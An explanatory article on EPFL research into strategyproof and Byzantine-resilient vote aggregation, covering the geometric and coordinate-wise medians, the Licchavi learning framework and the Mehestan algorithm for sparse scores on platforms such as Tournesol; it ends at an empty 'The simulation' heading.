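# Strategyproof learning and robust voting research at EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory

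## Combining the judgments of people who may misreport them

Strategyproof learning and robust voting are closely related lines of research in computer science and economics on how an algorithm can merge many people's judgments into one result when some of those people have reasons to misreport what they think. A "voter" is anyone whose judgments go into the result, whether they cast a ballot, rate videos or label training data.

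Content moderation is the usual example. A platform must decide what to remove, label and recommend, and its users will never all agree. It can collect users' numerical scores for individual posts or videos and publish a combined score for each. Or it can ask each user for a preference vector, a list of numbers that specifies a whole policy, such as the shares of a budget or the settings of a moderation filter, and combine these vectors into one.

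Ordinary ballots are impractical for choices of this size. Many voting systems require each voter to rank or score every option, and El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, point out that the number of options typically grows very quickly as dimensions are added. A filter with twenty on-off switches has more than a million configurations, but a voter can specify a preferred one with a vector of twenty entries. Some earlier projects trained a model of each voter and had the models vote on every case, which is too slow for a platform that makes billions of decisions a day. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to merge the voters' models once, in advance. Merging them is also a vote over vectors, because a machine-learning model is a vector of parameters.

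People have a strong incentive to cheat in such votes. *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and Hoang, 2021) reports that two in three YouTube views come from algorithmic recommendations, so a company or political movement that can tilt the recommender has a lot to gain. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) cites Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

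### The laboratory and the four papers

These three papers come from authors in or close to the Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Rachid Guerraoui, a specialist in distributed algorithms according to the Collège de France, heads the laboratory. In distributed computing, many machines work on one task, and much of the theory concerns machines that fail or become malicious. That theory extends fairly easily to people who supply data and may misreport it.

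Sadegh Farhadkhani and Youssef Allouah both completed doctorates with Guerraoui in 2025, according to EPFL's page on Guerraoui. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi completed one with Guerraoui in 2020 and was at École Polytechnique in France when the geometric median paper came out. Oscar Villemaud lists EPFL as an affiliation. Lê Nguyên Hoang was at EPFL in 2021 and later listed Calicarpa and the Tournesol Association. Hoang is co-founder and president of Tournesol, according to a profile in Polytechnique Insights. Tournesol is an open-source platform where people compare two YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely.

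The paper on the geometric median dates from June 2021 and appeared at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, in 2023. *Strategyproof Learning*, also from 2021, introduced Licchavi, a framework that learns one shared model together with a personal model for each voter. *Robust Sparse Voting* first circulated in February 2022 and appeared at AISTATS in 2024. It presents Mehestan, an algorithm for when each voter scores only a few items.

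The fourth work, *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022; revised September 2024), describes the scoring software that has run on Tournesol since September 2023. The software adapts Mehestan but is mainly the work of the Tournesol Association. Seven of the paper's nine authors belong to the association, only Villemaud and Bérangère Colbois list EPFL as their affiliation, and Guerraoui is not an author.

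### Why averaging fails

Suppose five voters score a video and the platform publishes the mean. Four report 2, 4, 5 and 6. The fifth thinks the video deserves a 10. If the fifth voter reports 10, the mean is 5.4.

A fifth voter who knows or can guess the other scores can do better. The others add up to 17, so the voter can get a mean of exactly 10 by reporting 5 × 10 − 17 = 33. The same calculation works for a target of 1,000 or −1,000, and adding more honest voters only means that the voter has to tell a bigger lie. This is why El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the average "arbitrarily manipulable" by a single voter.

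The problem gets worse when another voter responds by misreporting too. The first voter, who wants a 2, can bring the mean back down to 2 by reporting −38. The fifth then needs to report 73 to counter this. The two never reach a point where both are content to stop, and by now the platform can't learn anything about the video from either number.

Capping the scale reduces the damage from exaggeration but doesn't remove the reason to exaggerate. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and the fifth voter wants a 7. If they report 7, the mean is 4.8. If they report 10, the mean is 5.4, which is closer to what they want, but the platform then stores a score that doesn't match their judgment.

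The median is the middle score. If the fifth voter honestly reports 10, the ordered scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the median is 5. It is still 5 if the voter reports 33. Whatever the fifth voter reports, the median stays between 4 and 5, so an honest 10 already produces the closest possible result to 10. In general, a voter who wants a result above the median can change it only by reporting a score below it, which lowers the median.

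A rule with this property is strategyproof: no voter can do better than report their true preference, whatever the others report. Since few rules manage that, the EPFL authors also use a graded version. Write t for a voter's target, that is, the result they would most like. A rule is α-strategyproof if, for every possible lie,

distance(result of honesty, t) ≤ (1 + α) × distance(result of the lie, t).

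When α = 0, α-strategyproofness is ordinary strategyproofness. When α = 0.5, a person who reports honestly gets a result at most 1.5 times as far from their target as the result of their best lie. In the capped example, the result is 2.2 from the target if the person is honest and 1.6 if they lie, a ratio of 1.375, so the capped mean cannot be α-strategyproof for any α below 0.375. The uncapped mean fails for every α, because a person can lie to put the result exactly on a target that an honest report would miss.

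The measure is a ratio, so it can be high even when little is at stake. A lie that cuts a miss from 0.02 to 0.01 counts the same as one that cuts it from 20 to 10.

### Strategic voters and malicious voters

The fifth voter in the example is a strategic voter, someone who misreports when that brings the result closer to what they want. A malicious voter may report anything, including reports meant only to cause damage. Computer scientists usually call such participants "Byzantine", after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan of attack even though some are traitors. In their slides for *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues describe the malicious voter as "omniscient but not omnipotent". Roughly, such a voter may know everything about the rule and the other ballots but cannot change anyone else's ballot.

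Byzantine resilience, the counterpart to strategyproofness, guarantees that a minority behaving arbitrarily has only a limited effect on the result. It does not make strategyproofness redundant, even though a strategic voter looks like a milder version of a malicious one. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the two properties separately, and simple cases show why they have to.

A strategyproof rule can still be vulnerable to malicious voters. A dictatorship, which copies the first voter's report and ignores the rest, is strategyproof because the first voter gets what they ask for and nobody else can affect the result. But a malicious first voter can choose any result they like. The geometric median is robust, since no minority can move it arbitrarily far, but it is not strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a single strategic voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under it.

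The two guarantees also rest on different assumptions about the crowd. Byzantine resilience requires honest voters to outnumber or outweigh malicious ones, and Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) concede in *Tournesol* that no algorithmic trick can protect against a majority of malicious data sources. It may be fair to assume that saboteurs are a minority, but strategic voters could easily be most of the electorate, because anyone who cares about the outcome has a motive to exaggerate, which strategyproofness addresses directly.

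A rule might limit the harm exaggeration does to the result and still leave the recorded data full of exaggerated scores, which other people may then use to train other algorithms. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that this could make whole training datasets less trustworthy.

Discarding outliers can guard against exaggerated preferences, but it can also exclude honest voters with minority views, because a filter based only on distance treats them the same as liars. The method is safer for thermometer readings of one room, where a reading far from all the others is probably a fault and deleting it does little harm. In the five-voter example, the honest 10 is the report most likely to be deleted. The median needs no such filter. It counts that voter's ballot, which moves the result from 4.5, the median of 2, 4, 5 and 6, to 5.

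### Medians in several dimensions, and the unit force principle

On a line there is one natural median. With vectors there are at least two, and they can disagree.

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median separately in each dimension. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reported vectors. Suppose three voters report (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 0). The first coordinates are 0, 2 and 4, with median 2, and the second are 0, 2 and 0, with median 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (2, 0). The geometric median is about (2, 1.15).

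The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees changes the result for the same three voters to (2, 2) in the original coordinates. The geometric median does not change, because rotation preserves distances. This dependence on the axes looks like a serious flaw for a map. It matters less for a moderation policy, where each axis is a separate question, such as how strictly to treat violence, and the axes may have a meaning of their own.

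El-Mhamdi and colleagues interpret the geometric median physically. Each voter pulls a point towards their reported vector with a force of exactly one, however far away it is, and the point comes to rest at the geometric median, where the pulls cancel. This is because the total distance is smallest where its gradient vanishes, and the gradient of the distance to a single vector always has length one. In the example, the voter at (2, 2) pulls straight up with force one. The other two pull outwards and downwards. Their sideways pulls cancel, and each contributes a downward force of one half. If the point lands exactly on a voter's vector, that voter holds it in place with whatever force, up to one, is needed to balance the other pulls.

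The geometric median satisfies the unit force principle, under which each voter pulls the result towards their preference with a force of at most one. The principle was proposed as a more rigorous form of "one voter, one vote". The mean violates it because minimising the sum of squared distances makes a voter's pull grow with the distance between the result and their reported preference, so voters can pull harder by exaggerating. If the report at (2, 2) changes to (2, 200), the mean moves from (2, 0.67) to (2, 66.67). The geometric median stays where it is because that voter still pulls in the same direction with the same force.

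The coordinate-wise median also satisfies the principle when force is measured differently. Farhadkhani and colleagues measure a pull by its largest component, which lets each voter pull with force one along every axis at once. The principle is therefore not a basis for choosing between the two medians. It also does not guarantee strategyproofness, because it limits only how hard a voter can pull, and a strategic voter may still profit from pulling in a false direction.

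### What voting theory had already settled

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three alternatives can win, and voters may rank them in any order, then every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. Every other rule gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to lie. For example, a supporter of a hopeless candidate may vote for the lesser evil instead. Slinko and White (2008) strengthened this result in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, showing that under any such non-dictatorial rule, a voter will sometimes have an incentive to vote strategically and know that they cannot end up worse off, however many like-minded voters do the same.

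Restricting the preferences voters may have makes more strategyproof rules possible. When voters choose a score on a line, a mild restriction is that each voter has one favourite value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules in which each voter reports only their favourite value. He showed that every strategyproof and efficient rule that treats all voters alike is a median of the voters' ballots and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. (A rule is efficient if no other result would suit some voter better without suiting another worse.) For instance, the median of the scores 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10 is 5, and adding two fixed ballots at 3 lowers it to 4. Fixed ballots can thus make the result more cautious,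 and honesty remains every voter's best policy because no voter controls them.

Moulin called an extension to two dimensions "a difficult but motivating goal". Kim and Roush (1984) supplied one in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, for voters who want the result as near as possible to their own point. They proved that if a strategyproof rule treats voters alike and its result never jumps when a report changes slightly, it must be a generalised median taken coordinate by coordinate in some coordinate system. The geometric median does not have that form, so by their theorem it is not exactly strategyproof in the plane. The theorem leaves open whether it is approximately strategyproof.

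Kim and Roush found that rules of this kind cannot be efficient in three or more dimensions, meaning that they sometimes choose an outcome every voter likes less than an available alternative. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three voters divide a budget among three recipients, and each wants to give everything to a different one (1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; and 0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median gives them no reason to misreport these preferences, but in each coordinate two of the three voters report zero, so the result is (0, 0, 0) and nobody receives any money. The geometric median splits the budget into equal thirds, which every voter prefers because it is about 0.82 from their ideal, while the empty budget is at a distance of 1.

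## The geometric median and Licchavi against strategic voters

Kim and Roush's theorem implies that some voters can gain by lying under the geometric median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set out to measure how much they can gain.

### Exaggeration in two dimensions

They begin with three voters. For illustration, suppose the first is at (0, 0), the second is far away at (1,000,000, 0), and the third is strategic and wants (0, 4). Each voter pulls the geometric median toward their reported position with equal force, and the three pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart. Near the other two voters, the second voter's pull is almost directly to the right. If the third voter reports (0, 4), the median is at about (1.15, 2), which is 2.31 from their target. If they report (0, 6), their best lie, the median is at about (1.73, 3), which is 2 from their target. An honest report therefore leaves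 the median about 1.15 times as far from the target as the best lie does.

This lie would be useless on a line, because a voter who exaggerates still pulls in the same direction with the same force. In the plane, exaggerating can change the direction. The direction from (1.15, 2) to (0, 6) is steeper than the direction to (0, 4), so the voter pulls more upwards and less to the left. The result moves right, which the voter doesn't want, but it also moves up, and that gain outweighs the loss.

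### A flattened set of reachable outcomes

The gain can be much larger than 15 percent. Suppose many other voters form four equal groups at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). They are polarised on the first dimension and nearly agree on the second. A single strategic voter can move the result to any point where the others' pulls add up to a force of at most one, but to no other points. The voter's best lie puts the result at the reachable point nearest the target.

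If the result shifts slightly along the first dimension, it moves almost straight towards half the voters and away from the other half, so their pulls hardly change direction and there is little resistance. If it shifts along the second dimension, all the pulls turn to oppose the shift. The resistance is 100 times as strong, so the reachable outcomes form an ellipse about 100 times as long in the first dimension as in the second.

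An honest voter pulls straight towards their target. A strategic voter can bring the result closer to the target by putting more of that pull into the first dimension, where it moves the result 100 times as far. For the worst-placed target, an honest vote leaves the result 5.05 times as far away as the best lie does. With groups at ±X instead of ±10, this factor is (1 + X²)/(2X), which grows without limit as X increases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this construction to prove their Theorem 1, which states that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α.

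In the proof's construction, the honest result misses the voter's target by only V^(−3/2), where V is the number of other voters. With 10,000 other voters, the miss is one millionth. More generally, a lie cannot bring the result closer to the target by more than the width of the reachable set, which shrinks in proportion to 1/V. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a voter's target must be in a very precise place for the gain to be large, and that strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

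They are more worried about what happens when everybody misreports their preferences. A voter's best misreport is closer to the polarised axis than their true preference, so strategic voters play down their views on everything else. The reported vectors then look even more polarised than the real preferences, which gives the next voter more incentive to misreport, and the vote could end up being only about the most divisive question.

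### A guarantee for large electorates

Theorem 1 concerns the worst possible set of ballots. For more ordinary ballots, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the other voters' reports are independent draws from a smooth probability distribution in at least five dimensions. Their Theorem 2 then gives a value of α that depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance to the voters, taken at the geometric median. H measures how strongly the crowd resists a small shift in each direction. The value is the skewness of H:

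Skew(H) = max over x of ‖x‖ ‖Hx‖ / (xᵀHx) − 1.

The fraction is large when H turns some vector x through a wide angle. If x is the direction from the honest result to the target, Hx is the direction perpendicular to the edge of the reachable set. When x and Hx point the same way, the honest result is already the reachable point nearest the target. The wider the angle between them, the more a voter can gain by lying.

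To prove the theorem, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the reachable set is nearly an ellipsoid when there are many voters. The distance to a voter has a kink at that voter's position, which would spoil the approximation if someone voted very close to the median, but random vectors are rarely that close together in five or more dimensions. With enough voters, the guarantee holds with probability arbitrarily close to one and up to an arbitrarily small error, but the theorem doesn't specify how many voters are enough.

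The skewness depends on Λ, the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which is roughly the resistance in the stiffest direction divided by the resistance in the loosest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the skewness is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and at most Λ − 1, and that it equals the lower bound in two dimensions. By the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices of this kind, it equals the lower bound in every dimension. This is useful because Theorem 2 applies only in five or more dimensions. For Λ = 4, α is 0.25. For Λ = 100, α is 4.05, while the paper's upper bound is 99.

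The guarantee is reassuring at an α of 0.25 but not at 4.05, so its usefulness depends on how polarised the electorate is. H also describes the votes people report, so if they have already flattened their reports for strategic reasons, the guarantee is weaker than their real preferences would suggest.

In the paper's only experiment, a simulation, El-Mhamdi and colleagues drew 500,000 vectors from a two-dimensional normal distribution with variance c along one axis and 1/c along the other. They added 5,000 strategic voters with a common target, about 1 percent of the voting power, chose a target that looked vulnerable, and searched a grid for the best lie. The gain from lying rose with c, as the theory predicts. But the theorem needs five dimensions and considers a single strategic voter, so the simulation doesn't meet its conditions. A grid search can also miss the best lie, so the results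 show only that gains of at least this size are possible.

### Voters who care more about some dimensions

So far we have assumed that voters care equally about every dimension. If a voter instead weighs the dimensions by a matrix S and wants to minimise ‖S(result − t)‖, where t is their target, then S⁻¹HS⁻¹ replaces H in the bound. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state this as Theorem 3 but only sketch the proof.

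If H has diagonal entries 1 and 4, the first dimension is the polarised one, and a voter who cares equally about both dimensions has an α of 0.25. A voter who cares twice as much about the second dimension gains nothing by lying, because both entries become 1. But people often care most about the questions that divide them. For a voter who cares five times as much about the first dimension, the entries become 1/25 and 4, their ratio is 100, and α rises to 4.05.

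The proposed remedy is the skewed geometric median. It stretches the space with a matrix Σ, finds the geometric median there, and undoes the stretching. Write H_Σ for the Hessian that results. The bound falls to zero when H_Σ is proportional to S². (The theorem as printed has S^(1/2), apparently a slip, since that does not make the paper's own formula vanish. The proof of a corollary in the appendix has S².)

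El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain the remedy as weakening voters' pulls along polarised dimensions, so that voters lose more by exaggerating there. Their formulas seem to strengthen those pulls instead. For the special case of voters who care equally about everything, they give H^(−1/2) as a suitable matrix. It stretches the polarised axis relative to the others, which makes pulls along it relatively stronger. An honest voter's pull then already leans towards that axis, and the voter gains nothing by tilting it further. Skewing doesn't always help. In the example with four groups, stretching or shrinking either axis leaves Λ at exactly 100.

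Finding the right matrix Σ is hard because changing it also moves the median and changes the Hessian there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues left open whether a suitable matrix always exists, whether it is unique and how to compute it. They proved that if two voters' matrices S are not proportional, no skewed geometric median removes both voters' incentive to lie.

### Licchavi: learning from answers

Few people could write down the vector they want, especially if it holds a model's parameters. Licchavi infers this vector from their answers to questions. It is named after a clan in ancient India known for proto-democracy. The work is a preprint, first subtitled *Building Trustworthy User-Generated Datasets* and later *Collecting Trustworthy User-Generated Datasets*.

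Each voter n supplies a dataset Dₙ of questions and answers. Licchavi fits a personal model θₙ to each dataset and a shared model ρ to the personal models, all at once, by minimising

Σₙ L(θₙ | Dₙ) + w Σₙ Σᵢ √(δₙ² + (θₙᵢ − ρᵢ)²), where δₙ = δ_c / √(1 + |Dₙ|).

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its voter's answers. The second penalises differences between the personal models and the shared one, parameter by parameter. The constants w and δ_c set the penalty's strength and smoothness.

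Many earlier methods penalise the squared difference, which has the same weakness as the mean. In Licchavi, a voter's pull along each axis never exceeds w, and it is weaker for voters who have given few answers. With δ_c = 10, a voter whose model differs from the shared one by 1 along some axis pulls with a force of 0.20w after 3 answers, 0.71w after 99 and 0.995w after 9,999. As answers accumulate, the penalty approaches the sum of absolute differences that the coordinate-wise median minimises.

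A strategic voter in this system falsifies answers rather than vectors, which allows far more ways to lie. Farhadkhani and colleagues reduce this problem to the simpler one in which voters report false models directly. A voter can produce any shared model that a false dataset would produce by reporting that same model as their own. Conversely, a voter who wants Licchavi to adopt a false personal model can answer many random questions as that model would. The data's pull on the personal model grows with each answer while the shared model's pull on it stays bounded, so Licchavi adopts the false model after enough answers. Under a technical condition on L, which linear and logistic regression meet under mild assumptions, Licchavi is therefore α-strategyproof against false data exactly when it is α-strategyproof against false models.

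A companion paper, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), proves a similar equivalence for federated learning, in which people keep their data on their own devices and send only gradients, the directions in which they want the shared model to move. Falsifying data turns out to be as powerful as sending arbitrary gradients, which looks like a much stronger attack and which critics had called unrealistic. The proof assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a system that recovers the model of anyone who supplies enough honest data. If a voter can steer the shared model to a target with gradients that converge, some false dataset brings the model as close to that target as the voter likes, and the reverse also holds. In the paper's experiments, a single attacker with very little false data severely damaged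 systems that penalized squared distance. Replacing the squared distance with a smoothed version of the plain distance, which also limits each voter's pull, stopped arbitrary manipulation.

### What Licchavi guarantees

According to the abstract of the Licchavi paper, "no user can gain much" by answering dishonestly. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's Theorem 1, which states that there is no α for which Licchavi is α-strategyproof in general, whether the voter wants to influence the shared model or another voter's personal model. In the two-dimensional counterexample, the crowd resists much more strongly in one direction than in the other, as it does with the geometric median, and these directions are slightly rotated from the axes.

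Theorem 2 shows that Licchavi is strategyproof, with α = 0, if L also splits into a separate term for each parameter. Each parameter is then decided by its own one-dimensional vote. A voter can move that parameter only within some interval, and an honest report already puts it at the point in the interval nearest the voter's target. As the reduction requires, the theorem assumes that the honest voter answers enough questions, and it allows a vanishingly small error.

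Few useful models meet the condition. Even in linear regression, an answer to a question with features (1, 1) gives an error term (θ₁ + θ₂ − answer)², in which the two parameters interact. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest rotating the axes separately for each voter to approximately remove such interactions, but leave open how to compute the rotations.

For the general case they offer a measure called crookedness. If a matrix M describes the crowd's resistance,

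Crooked(M) = max over x, min over y with the same signs as x, of ‖x‖ ‖My‖ / (xᵀMy) − 1.

Setting y = x gives the skewness, so crookedness is never larger than skewness, and it can be much smaller. If M is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the skewness is 4.05 and the crookedness is zero. By Theorem 3, Licchavi is Crooked(M)-strategyproof when the other voters' combined influence is exactly quadratic. With many voters it should be close to quadratic, but Farhadkhani and colleagues leave the proof of that to future work. "No user can gain much" is therefore a fair summary for separable models, but it is not yet established for the others.

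The experiment tested accuracy and included no strategic voter, so it doesn't settle the question. Farhadkhani and colleagues pretrained a small language model with five million parameters and fine-tuned its last layer on tweets by 100 Twitter users from the 2016 US presidential election. They measured how often the correct next word was among the model's top three guesses. Licchavi and a method with a squared penalty improved the shared model by similar amounts, so the bounded pull seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least on this task. But a language model's loss is not separable, so the exact guarantee would not have applied even if someone had tried to cheat.

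### Choosing between the two medians

If the main concern is getting voters to report honestly, the coordinate-wise median is the better rule. It is exactly strategyproof however polarised the voters are, even when they care more about some axes than others, which makes the geometric median less strategyproof. With an even number of voters, it must always take the lower or always take the upper of the two middle scores, because taking their midpoint gives voters a reason to exaggerate. It does not protect against collusion. In the budget example, where it leaves every recipient with nothing, all three voters would be better off if they agreed to report equal thirds.

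The geometric median gives equal thirds without any such agreement. Its result always lies in the convex hull of the votes, meaning it is a weighted average of them, so if every ballot is a valid budget, the result is too. This seems a good enough reason to accept some strategic voting when a ballot's entries have to fit together, as they do in a budget. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also show that if 30 percent of voters collude, they can move the result away from the honest voters' median by at most 1.11 times the distance from that median to the farthest honest voter. At 49 percent the factor is 3.6.

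The coordinate-wise median also leaves voters further from the result on average than the geometric median, which by definition minimises the total distance. In the budget example, the total is 2.45 for the geometric median and 3, or 22 percent more, for the empty budget that the coordinate-wise median gives. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) shows that, in the plane with an odd number of voters, the coordinate-wise median's total distance is at most 1.12 times the minimum for three voters, and that this worst-case factor approaches 1.41 as the number of voters grows.

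The best known bound for d dimensions was √d, or a factor of 10 in 100 dimensions. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, replaced it with √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, in any number of dimensions, and found examples that approach this bound as the dimension grows. A platform can therefore use the median mechanism to vote on thousands of parameters and get exact strategyproofness, with a total distance at most about 55 percent greater than under the geometric median. This figure somewhat overstates the difference, because it assumes that everyone would have been honest under the geometric median.

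*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) proved that, with at least three voters and in any number of dimensions, the coordinate-wise median has the lowest worst-case cost of any strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and involves no randomness. Treating voters unequally can help in small groups. With four voters in three or more dimensions, counting one voter's ballot twice lowers the worst-case factor from at least 1.49 to 1.41, but this advantage disappears as the electorate grows.

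Jia's proof also shows why dependence on axes is hard to avoid. Suppose a strategyproof rule treats voters alike, follows unanimous votes, shifts its result when all votes shift together, and limits how far one voter can move the result. It must then fix a set of perpendicular axes and take the score at a fixed rank along each, such as the median or the second lowest. A rule that meets the other four conditions and, like the geometric median, gives the same result however the axes are drawn therefore cannot be exactly strategyproof in two or more dimensions.

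## Mehestan and Solidago: putting sparse scores on a common scale

The coordinate-wise and geometric medians both need a complete vector from every voter. Voters on a video platform can't supply one, because each watches only a tiny part of the catalogue. Allouah and colleagues study this situation, which they call sparse voting. It causes two difficulties that matter much less when everyone scores everything.

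One problem is that people use different scales. In peer review, junior reviewers may stick to "weak accept" and "weak reject" while others give extreme scores, and some reviewers are harsh on every paper. A harsh reviewer doesn't change the ranking if every reviewer reads every paper, because all the scores drop alike. But when each paper has only three reviewers, its rank depends on which reviewers it gets. The assignment is rarely random either, since some reviewers prefer to review good papers and others prefer papers that are easy to reject.

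The other is that a malicious voter may be the only one to score an item. A median protects an item only if most of the voters who scored it are honest. When there are more videos than honest voters can score, some will have no honest scores, and a single malicious voter can then set the median for those videos.

### A cap on each voter's influence

Since malicious voters may be the majority on some items, Allouah and colleagues do not require that they have no effect, only that the effect be small. Lipschitz resilience is a guarantee that removing any one voter changes each final score by no more than a chosen amount L:

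|score of item a with voter n − score of item a without voter n| ≤ L

for every item, every voter and every possible set of ballots. (This L is a number, unrelated to the loss function in Licchavi.) Together, F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L.

The mean fails this test because one voter can move it to any value. The median also fails, even with many voters. Suppose 1,000 voters give an item 0 and 1,000 give it 10, and the rule breaks ties by taking the middle score nearer to zero. The median is then 0, but one more voter who reports 10 moves it to 10.

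Allouah and colleagues therefore modify the median. Their quadratically regularised median, QrMed, is

QrMed_L(θ) = the z that minimises z²/(2L) + Σₙ |z − θₙ|,

where the sum runs over the voters who scored the item. The sum alone would give the ordinary median, with each voter pulling with a force of one. The extra term acts as a spring that pulls the result back towards zero with force z/L. With L = 0.1, a lone voter who reports a million moves the result from 0 to only 0.1, where the spring balances their pull. The extra voter in the example with 2,000 others also moves it to 0.1. The drawback is that items with few voters stay near zero. If ten voters all give an item a 5, QrMed gives it a 1.

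The other building block, the Lipschitz-robustified mean or LrMean, is an average that first clips extreme scores:

LrMean_L(θ) = the mean of the θₙ after moving each into the interval QrMed_{L/4}(θ) ± L × N/4,

where N is the number of voters who reported a score. The interval widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, LrMean equals the plain mean once there are 8Δ/L voters, although nobody has to tell the algorithm what Δ is. For scores between −1 and 1 and L = 0.1, that takes 80 voters. Allouah and colleagues found this the hardest part of the design.

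### Why normalising each ballot is not enough

A rule that gives every item a zero is perfectly resilient, so a second condition must ensure that the rule is useful. Sparse unanimity guarantees that the rule recovers preferences shared by all voters, even though they use different scales and score different items. Suppose all voters agree on the true scores, but each multiplies them by a positive number, adds another number, and reports only some of the results. A rule is sparsely unanimous if, for any true scores, there is a number N₀ such that the rule recovers them, up to a choice of scale, whenever two conditions hold. At least N₀ voters must have scored each item, and any two voters must have both scored some pair of items, with each voter giving the two items different scores. N₀ may depend on the true scores but not on who scored what.

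In the paper's example, half the voters subtract 1 from the true scores and skip item 4. The other half double the scores, add 2 and skip item 1.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First half, as reported | −3 | −2 | 0 | none |
| Second half, as reported | none | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First half, normalised | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | none |
| Second half, normalised | none | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
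| First half, common scale | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | none |
| Second half, common scale | none | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

Stretching each ballot so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1 does not put the ballots on a common scale, because the zero stands for item 1 on some ballots and item 2 on others. Averaging the normalised scores gives (0, 1/6, 5/6, 1), in which the middle gap is four times as large as each outer gap, when it should be twice as large.

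The damage can be much worse. Suppose 100 items have true scores from 1 to 100, and each voter scores items 1 and 2 and one other. After normalisation, the third item on every ballot gets a 1, whether its true score is 3 or 100. Ninety-eight items tie for first place, and the correlation with the true scores is about 0.24. Allouah and colleagues use this construction to prove that if a reasonable method normalises each ballot independently, no item-by-item mean, median or QrMed can make the result sparsely unanimous.

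### Mehestan's four steps

Mehestan, named after an early proto-parliament in Asia, therefore uses other voters' ballots to rescale each voter's scores. Malicious voters can try to exploit this by shrinking an opponent's scale until the opponent seems indifferent between all items. Mehestan limits this danger by using LrMean and QrMed wherever it combines information from different voters.

It begins with the ordinary normalisation. Write θₙₐ for voter n's normalised score for item a.

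It then looks for a scale factor for each voter. For voters n and m, it takes every pair of items a and b that both scored and both told apart, and computes

sₙₘ = the average of |θₘₐ − θₘᵦ| / |θₙₐ − θₙᵦ|.

In effect, m votes on how far to stretch n's scores. The scale factor is sₙ = 1 + LrMean_{L/7}(sₙₘ − 1), taken over all comparable voters m, so a voter with no comparable voters keeps a factor of 1. In the example, both halves put items 2 and 3 two thirds apart, so every factor is 1.

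The third step finds a shift for each voter. Over the items that n and m have in common,

τₙₘ = the average of sₘθₘₐ − sₙθₙₐ, and τₙ = LrMean_{L/7}(τₙₘ).

On items 2 and 3, the second half's normalised scores are lower than the first half's by 1/3. A voter in the first half gets a vote of 0 from each member of their own half and −1/3 from each member of the other, so their scores shift by the mean, −1/6. Scores in the second half shift by +1/6, and the halves then agree on both items. QrMed would have left both halves where they were, because each voter's votes are split evenly between 0 and ±1/3, and its regularisation term settles the tie at 0.

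Finally, Mehestan applies QrMed_{L/7} to the rescaled scores for each item. With enough voters, the result is (−1/6, 1/6, 5/6, 7/6), which has the true proportions.

The sevenths come from adding up the ways one voter can affect a final score. The voter's effect through the scale factors is at most L/7, and their direct vote in the last step adds at most L/7. The shifts account for 5L/7, because they depend on scale factors that the same voter has influenced.

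### How many voters the guarantee needs

Theorem 3 states that Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient and sparsely unanimous, with

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)².

It also guarantees that the best and worst items end up at least 1 apart. In the example, the gaps are 4 and 1, so N₀ = 128/L, or 1,280 voters per item at L = 0.1. For the 100 items with scores from 1 to 100, N₀ is 784,080 voters per item at the same L.

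These numbers are sufficient, but the true requirement can be much lower. In the four-item example, 82 voters in each half are enough. With only ten in each half, Mehestan wrongly ranks item 3 above item 4, which is better. Item 3, scored by all twenty voters, gets 0.29, while item 4, scored by only ten, gets 0.14.

Lowering L makes the system safer but requires more participation. At L = 0.1, five malicious voters might be enough to close a gap of 1 between two items, by lowering one and raising the other by 0.5 each. At L = 0.001, it would take 500 malicious voters, but N₀ in the example rises to 128,000. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every algorithm faces this trade-off or only theirs.

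Unanimity is also a weak test for a voting rule, since people mostly vote when they disagree. A stronger property, sparse majority, would require the rule to recover any preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can have this property, but the 2024 paper contains no proof. For example, if 1,001 voters hold one set of preferences and 1,000 hold the reverse, the result must reverse when one voter changes sides, but Lipschitz resilience lets that change move each score by at most 2L. A rule could meet both requirements only by keeping its scores close together.

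### The simulation

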